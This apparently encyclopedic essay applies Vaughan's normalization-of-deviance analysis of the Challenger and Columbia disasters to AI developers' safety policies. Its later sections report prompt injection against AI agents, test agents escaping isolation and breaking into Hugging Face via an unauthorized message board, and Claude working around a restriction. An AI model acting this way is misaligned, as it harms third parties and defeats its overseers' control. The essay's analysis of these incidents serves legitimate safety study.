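Diane Vaughan spent about ten years on that question. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that in 1986 she was looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation that was not a business. The Commission's report seemed to describe one, in which managers under pressure had broken rules to launch on time. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial apparent violations and found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in order, from 1977 to the launch, asking what people knew and believed at each point.

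Vaughan calls her method historical ethnography, the study of a past group's culture through the documents it left. The National Archives held over 122,000 pages of NASA documents, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified in public. Vaughan also obtained the engineering risk assessments for every launch and interviewed participants, including five key NASA managers in 1992. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct.

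Vaughan thinks the Commission went wrong because it had little time and already knew that the launch had ended in disaster. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called the seven who had opposed the launch and none who had favored it. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but he had not seen the charts for other parts, which used the same words. NASA had adopted the phrase before the first flight to describe the risks that remained after engineers had done what they could. Vaughan took this as evidence that the engineers had followed the safety procedure. Her argument does not answer Feynman's main criticism, that their reasons for accepting the risk were poor.

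Vaughan found that engineers and managers had gone through the same five steps again and again. They noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. The Commission's records of flight 51-B, which flew in April 1985, fit this sequence well:

| Step | What happened after flight 51-B |
|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Thiokol found a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inch and the secondary by 0.032 inch. A review in February had projected at most 0.070 and 0.004 inch. |
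| Acknowledgement | Marshall recorded that the primary O-ring had probably never sealed, and imposed a launch constraint. |
| Review | Mulloy attributed the damage to a ring that was faulty from the start and that the leak check had missed. |
| Acceptance | NASA raised the pressure of the check, and Mulloy waived the constraint. |
| Launch | Flight 51-F, the first that the constraint covered, took off on July 29, 1985. |

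Each acceptance then became the baseline for the next decision. Mulloy could waive the constraint again if new damage was within past experience, which now included a primary O-ring that had failed. Vaughan called this gradual process the normalization of deviance. No single decision looked reckless to the people involved. They had a new analysis each time, so they did not think they were relying on luck. But the analysis for 51-B had been wrong by a factor of nearly two and a half. The Commission calculated that the same error in a field joint would mean erosion of 0.225 inch, far beyond the 0.125 inch at which Mulloy knew a ring could still seal.

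Vaughan used three concepts to explain why this went on for so long. The first, the production of culture, concerns the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. They expected a new, reusable vehicle to come back with some damage. Most flights had no O-ring damage, and when damage did occur, it seemed to have a local cause they could fix. A few clean flights would follow, which suggested the fix had worked. By the time damage was frequent, they were used to it. They saw the incidents one at a time over several years, so they missed the trend that an outsider would have seen by looking at all of them at once.

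Vaughan's second concept is the culture of production, the norms of schedule, cost and procedure that NASA's staff took for granted. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes three demands on them. They had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative engineering from the Apollo program. Congress's budget cuts in the 1970s added a demand for economy and frequent flights, and the growth of contracting added many procedures to follow. The engineers had numbers showing that the joint worked, although they did not fully understand why. Stopping flights to find out would have been expensive, and following every procedure reassured them that their conclusion was sound.

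Managers and engineers shared these norms because nearly all the managers had trained as engineers. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. He explained that if a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost money, whereas with the joints "we were just eroding O-rings".

The third concept, structural secrecy, explains why nobody higher up intervened. Division of labor and hierarchy can keep information from people who need it even when nobody hides anything. At the lowest level of the flight readiness review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and neither included the doubts and contradictory data. Safety officials had the same difficulty because they depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

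Vaughan argues that all three processes operated again during the teleconference. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline because they knew the consequences of a late decision, and so they sent charts containing mistakes. NASA's managers judged the charts by their usual quantitative standards. During the caucus, nobody in Florida or Alabama could hear that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there expected the launch to be called off. Vaughan thinks the experts' qualitative judgment should have been enough to stop a launch in such unusual conditions, but nobody thought to depart from the normal procedure.

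### A theory about following rules

In Vaughan's account of the "normalization of deviance" at NASA, the O-rings deviated from what engineers had predicted, and the engineers and managers mostly did what the protocols required. Their conduct looked deviant only to outsiders and, after the accident, to themselves. The phrase suggests people who become used to breaking rules, and it is often understood that way. Even Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a sympathetic article based on an interview with Vaughan, describes the deviations as departures from "safety protocols".

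Vaughan's interpretation of the waivers depends on the difference between ignoring a rule and using an approved procedure to make an exception to it. When members of the Commission asked Mulloy why he would "waive" a launch constraint, they seemed to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed record of an extra review and of the engineering case for an exception. Stricter enforcement might have saved Challenger if managers had ignored the rules, but if the rules themselves let people approve worsening damage, enforcing them would have added paperwork without changing the decision.

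Vaughan goes too far, however, when she writes that "no rules were violated". Marshall broke one by not reporting the launch constraint to Johnson. The House committee wrote that Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, "may have violated" the policy on readiness reviews by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. It also found that NASA had waived its own launch criteria that morning without a valid technical reason. None of this shows that managers knew they were risking lives, so it does not refute her conclusion that the launch was a mistake. But the missing reports matter because they concerned the information that senior officials lacked. Structural secrecy explains why warnings became weaker as they moved upward, but it less fully explains why a manager did not send a warning that a rule required him to send.

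### Culture or power?

In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had explained Challenger by culture when she should have explained it by power. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol had the authority to overrule the engineers, and they used it the night before the launch.

Vaughan had partly addressed this point a year earlier, though not in reply to Perrow. She wrote in her 1998 article that "powerful elites set up the tragedy", meaning that Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders had struck political bargains that made cheap, routine flight a priority, expanded contracting and put civilians on the shuttle. This explanation gives power a large role, but mainly through decisions made years before the launch. It covers little of the power that some people on the teleconference had over others.

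Some of Vaughan's evidence can be read as showing either culture or power. An engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "really I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Vaughan quotes this as an example of a professional culture in which engineers accept hierarchy, but Perrow could reasonably call it a description of power.

The participants' testimony about pressure raises a similar problem. Lund and Boisjoly described having to prove that the launch was unsafe, while Mason and Hardy remembered an ordinary discussion. Vaughan accepts that NASA's managers were unusually harsh in challenging Thiokol and intimidated its staff. But she argues that production pressure mostly influenced people before they consciously weighed anything. This is plausible but makes her theory hard to test, because she can count both reports and denials of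 pressure as signs of the same culture.

She has better evidence against the simpler view that NASA always put the schedule first. The agency had postponed Challenger's launch three times and the previous mission's seven times. The booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had once caused a two-month delay. They could stop a launch when they had a case that NASA's managers recognized.

Accounts differ on how far the engineers had agreed to the earlier flights. Vaughan says that Boisjoly considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the teleconference. In a 2002 paper, Boisjoly, Robison and colleagues wrote instead that the engineers thought no shuttle should fly until someone had fixed the joint. Boisjoly's testimony in 1986 is closer to Vaughan's version. He told the Commission that tests of how the O-rings would perform in the first moments after ignition had been "my comfort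 basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions within the range of past flights.

Culture therefore seems to explain the years of accepted damage better than power does, since engineers who later objected were helping to write the cases for flying at the time. Power explains more about the caucus, when these engineers objected and four managers decided without them.

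Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to the argument itself. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. Vaughan reports that he felt stripped of his capacity to act, and she describes her own explanation as deterministic. She does not think it excuses anyone, and wrote in 1998 that people must be held responsible for actions that cause harm. But she argues that punishing or replacing those people is not enough, because their successors would face the same pressures. Boisjoly's objection still has some merit, since he and McDonald worked in the same culture as everyone else and argued against the launch.

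### From Challenger to Columbia

NASA fixed the joint by adding a third O-ring, heaters to keep the rubber warm, and a metal lip on the tang to limit joint rotation. It also replaced the putty with insulation that sealed under pressure. The shuttle returned to flight on September 29, 1988, and no booster joint caused another accident.

The organisational changes were less thorough. NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters in 1986, but the House committee already found it unclear what part the office would play in redesigning the joint and recertifying the shuttle. Vaughan warned at the end of her 1996 book that the budget pressures of the 1980s had returned and that few of the leaders who had lived through Challenger remained. She expected the system to produce another accident.

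On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. At launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and punctured the front edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole as the shuttle returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which reported that August, found that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. The shuttle's original specifications did not allow for such debris, but over the years NASA had come to treat the damage as routine repair work. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters, and managers decided to keep flying while engineers studied the problem. A few days after the accident, the program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarks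 that Dittemore's predecessor might have said the same of O-ring erosion before Challenger.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The CAIB concluded that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, much as Lund had described in 1986. It also found that the headquarters safety office never gained the independence the Presidential Commission intended, because safety staff at the centres still relied on money from the programmes they were checking. The board gave NASA's organisation and history the same weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

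Vaughan helped shape this apparently strong confirmation of her theory, so it was not independent. She worked for the CAIB as a consultant and then on its research and writing staff. According to her curriculum vitae, she wrote chapter 8 of its report, which presents history as a cause of both accidents. The board gave organisational causes such prominence partly at her urging.

Her prediction of another accident is also weak evidence by itself. At the engineers' old estimate of one loss in 100 flights, the chance of at least one more loss in the 88 flights from the return to service through Columbia was about 59 percent, by this reference's calculation. The details of the Columbia accident support her more. The foam strikes, the decision to fly on after October 2002 and the requests for pictures are on record, regardless of who wrote the chapter interpreting them. They show NASA again accepting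 damage that its designers had not allowed for, after Challenger had made the danger of doing so widely known.

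## Does the lesson apply to companies that build AI?

The programmer Dan Luu applied the idea to software teams in *Normalization of deviance* (2015), a use of the term he said he had never seen before. Many companies he knew of used a tool called flaky, meant for automatic tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. His colleagues guessed that it ran such a test several times and reported a failure if any run failed, but companies used it to report a pass if any run passed. Luu also described how new employees are shocked by a bad practice, hear from older colleagues that everyone knows about it, get used to it, and later reassure the next arrival. In most of his technical examples, people skip a rule, such as trying a change on a few machines before installing it on all of them, because it seems inefficient. This matches the popular meaning of the phrase, but the engineers Vaughan studied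 mostly followed their rules.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages and messages an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's argument that vendors treat the output of these models as reliable although they know it is not. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human oversight, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

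Feynman's objection to relying on past flights is even stronger here because an attacker, unlike the hot gas that burned the shuttle's O-rings, can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. A year without a serious attack may only mean that nobody has tried very hard. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing harm. Luu's history of the industry suggests they might not, since he thought Google and Microsoft had become serious about security only after embarrassing failures.

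### Barkett and colleagues' argument

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the companies building the most capable AI are repeating NASA's mistake. It compares them with the organisations behind Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. It identifies four mechanisms in these accidents and argues that AI companies show all four at once.

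Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as happened on the Thiokol teleconference, so anyone who wants to delay a release must justify the delay. This would be the closest parallel to Challenger, but they offer little evidence for it. They cite four general works on AI competition, three of them from 2018 or earlier, and do not identify a release that a company approved in this way.

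The paper's second mechanism is false assurance from prior success, in which companies treat good scores on standard tests and earlier successful releases as evidence that the next model is safe. The paper points out that models have often passed such tests while behaving in worrying ways that the tests were not built to detect. This shows that the tests are unreliable, but not that a company approved a model because the previous one had caused no disaster, which is the inference Feynman criticized at NASA.

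The evidence for structural secrecy is a series of public resignations. Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart and have different incentives, so warnings may not reach the people who make decisions. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2024, saying that it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But Leike was an executive himself and led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His complaint suggests that OpenAI's leaders heard the warnings and set other priorities. That fits Perrow's explanation of Challenger, which is based on power, better than it fits structural secrecy.

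The argument about weak independent oversight has the best support, because AI companies publish their oversight arrangements. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled objections from their own engineers. AI companies similarly write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues describe this as an erosion of oversight, though AI companies never had a regulator like the FAA whose independence could erode.

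All three of their historical cases ended in disaster. The authors chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same mechanisms end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. AI companies therefore probably have the problem too. But if nearly every hazardous industry has it, its presence is of little use in predicting which company will have an accident.

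Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, that "consistency is not proof". One would expect resignations and revised safety policies at companies drifting toward an accident, but also at companies learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose comparing successive versions of a company's policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance.

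### A forum post on Apollo and Challenger

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post from spring 2026, compares NASA's launch schedule with the competition that drives AI releases. It contrasts both with the Apollo program, which NASA halted for 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used the model to debug the software for testing it, and said it was monitoring the risk. The post argues that this follows the same pattern as the O-rings, in which insiders recorded a problem and then accepted it. However, this is a single disclosed incident so far, and the post doesn't cite any rule that Anthropic broke.

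The author also accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required stricter ones as models became more capable. According to the post, Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before it trained models that needed level 3. The company's documents support the accusation only in part. Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025, two months before it first activated level 3, the company had specified some capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. But in February 2026 the company conceded that its higher levels were still "largely undefined" (Anthropic, 2026).

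### Testing the parallel

Vaughan's cycle is a stricter test than a general resemblance to Challenger. A company meets it only if it stated a standard in advance, departed from it, officially accepted the departure, and later used that acceptance as the baseline for another decision. The later decision distinguishes drift from a single exception.

Rehberger's case meets these conditions only loosely. Security engineers have long held that a program should not act on untrusted text, and many agents now do. If that principle is the standard, these agents depart from it. But the principle is a custom of the profession, and Willison's extracts contain no example of a vendor that adopted it as a limit for its own agents and then formally accepted a breach. Rehberger does describe vendors becoming less cautious over time, which resembles the last condition, but he describes a general trend rather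 than a series of decisions.

Anthropic's policy is easier to assess because the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. A minor episode from 2024 meets all four conditions. The policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic judged that the delay had posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months for later rounds, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

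That is a sensible reason, and few people would see a three-day delay as the start of a disaster. The four conditions describe how an organisation relaxes a standard, and some standards should be relaxed. Relaxing them at NASA was dangerous because the engineering explanations behind the decision were wrong. A slightly more worrying item in the same review concerns a safety buffer that Anthropic's policy had included so that tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic found that it could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates and amended the policy to note this.

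The main case from 2026 is the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version replaced it with a commitment that depends on competitors. For highly capable models, Anthropic now commits to delay either when it is clearly in the lead and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it has not matched their precautions. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

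Anthropic clearly stated a standard in advance, but whether it departed from that standard is disputed. The company says it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it withdrew a rule it had not yet broken. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, adds that the policy had always allowed for revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. They have a point, since a promise to stop is worth little if the company can repeal it when stopping becomes likely. But a repealed promise alone does not fit Vaughan's cycle, which requires an event that the old rule should have stopped.

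Anthropic may have come close to one. Two weeks before the change, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those judgments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the case that crossing the threshold would have required.

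Anthropic adopted the looser commitment openly, so the official acceptance is clear. A later decision based on it is harder to find. By late May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. Its summaries of the revisions include a clearer statement that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, and a new power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews. They do not mention a release that the old commitment would have blocked. Any such decision should leave a record, because when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, its board and the trust must approve the reasoning, and Anthropic must discuss it in a published risk report.

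| Condition | Agents and hostile text | Anthropic's test interval, 2024 | Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stated in advance | Only as a professional custom | Met | Met |
| Departure | Met, if the custom counts | Met | Disputed |
| Official acceptance | Not shown | Met | Met for the new rule, not for a breach |
| Later decision builds on it | Claimed as a trend | Met | Not shown |

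The method that Barkett and colleagues propose also gives a mixed result for the 2026 change, which followed both new evidence and competitive pressure. Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the safety evidence was unclear. The company's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot call the risk low, but the results do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also cited "heightened competition".

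An earlier revision looks more like normalization. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it activated level 3 the same month. But the 2026 policy has a safeguard against this sort of drift. Anthropic says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to meet them.

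### Warnings and responses

Most of the inside evidence for drift comes from former employees. Besides Leike, Barkett and colleagues cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and William Saunders, who testified to the US Senate that year. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic with similar concerns about the industry, and *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried...* (Huo, 2026) reported fears among researchers that safety work was falling behind the race. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, but they know how decisions were made, much as McDonald and Boisjoly did at Thiokol. However, most of these complaints concern general priorities, while the four conditions require particular decisions.

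OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 supports both sides. In July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. There had been earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. The case would closely resemble the history of the O-rings if staff had reviewed those events and kept testing because little harm had followed, but it would be an ordinary failure of monitoring if they had missed the signs or been slow to act.

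OpenAI came to take the break-in more seriously after it happened. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was tightening safeguards, citing the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI also set out plans to tighten the security of its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning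 and centralize its incident response.

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after a warning. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the impact of these actions minimal.

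These responses differ from that of NASA, which kept the shuttle flying while engineers looked for a better seal. But they are limited evidence, because cutting off internet access during tests costs a company much less than delaying a product, and OpenAI slowed down only after its models had attacked another firm. A better test would be whether a company delays a profitable release over a problem that has not yet hurt anyone.

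### Where the comparison breaks down

Thiokol's engineers could measure erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and they had designed the joint to have none. AI developers seldom have such a baseline. They often cannot say whether a strange behavior is a fault or how a safe model should score. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, because practices that would look deviant against a mature standard become the standard. They may be right, but the lack of a baseline also makes it harder to prove or refute that a company has normalized deviance. The published policies are useful partly because they provide a standard, though the company that wrote a policy can change it.

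AI companies also discuss their risks much more openly than NASA did. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify.

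This openness raises a deeper problem for the analogy. On Vaughan's account, NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble, whereas Anthropic defends its new policy with a deliberate calculation that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Whether or not that calculation is right, it is closer to a conscious trade-off under competition than to a gradual loss of the ability to see danger. The two could still combine if other companies came to treat one company's deliberate exception as normal. Akhil Bhardwaj warns in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that if one company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take this as a "green light".

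### Which remedy follows?

If companies break their safety rules, the remedy is to enforce those rules. Anthropic has some ways to do this, including anonymous reporting by staff and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The company says this review covers procedure, not outcomes. A similar review at NASA would have caught Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint to Johnson, but it would probably have passed Mulloy's six waivers.

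If the rules themselves allow risk to grow, it matters who can stop a release and who has the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the authority to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Objections should get a written answer and go to someone outside that chain of command. A model should advance to wider use only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, so that nobody has to prove it dangerous to stop it. They also want evaluators who do not depend on AI companies for money or access, and an anonymous incident-reporting system like the one used in aviation.

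Anthropic's current policy is only a partial solution. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Giving someone else the power to say no would address the problem that Thiokol's engineers faced in the caucus, but it would not remove the pressure from competitors, who could carry on while one company waited. Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on this point, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.
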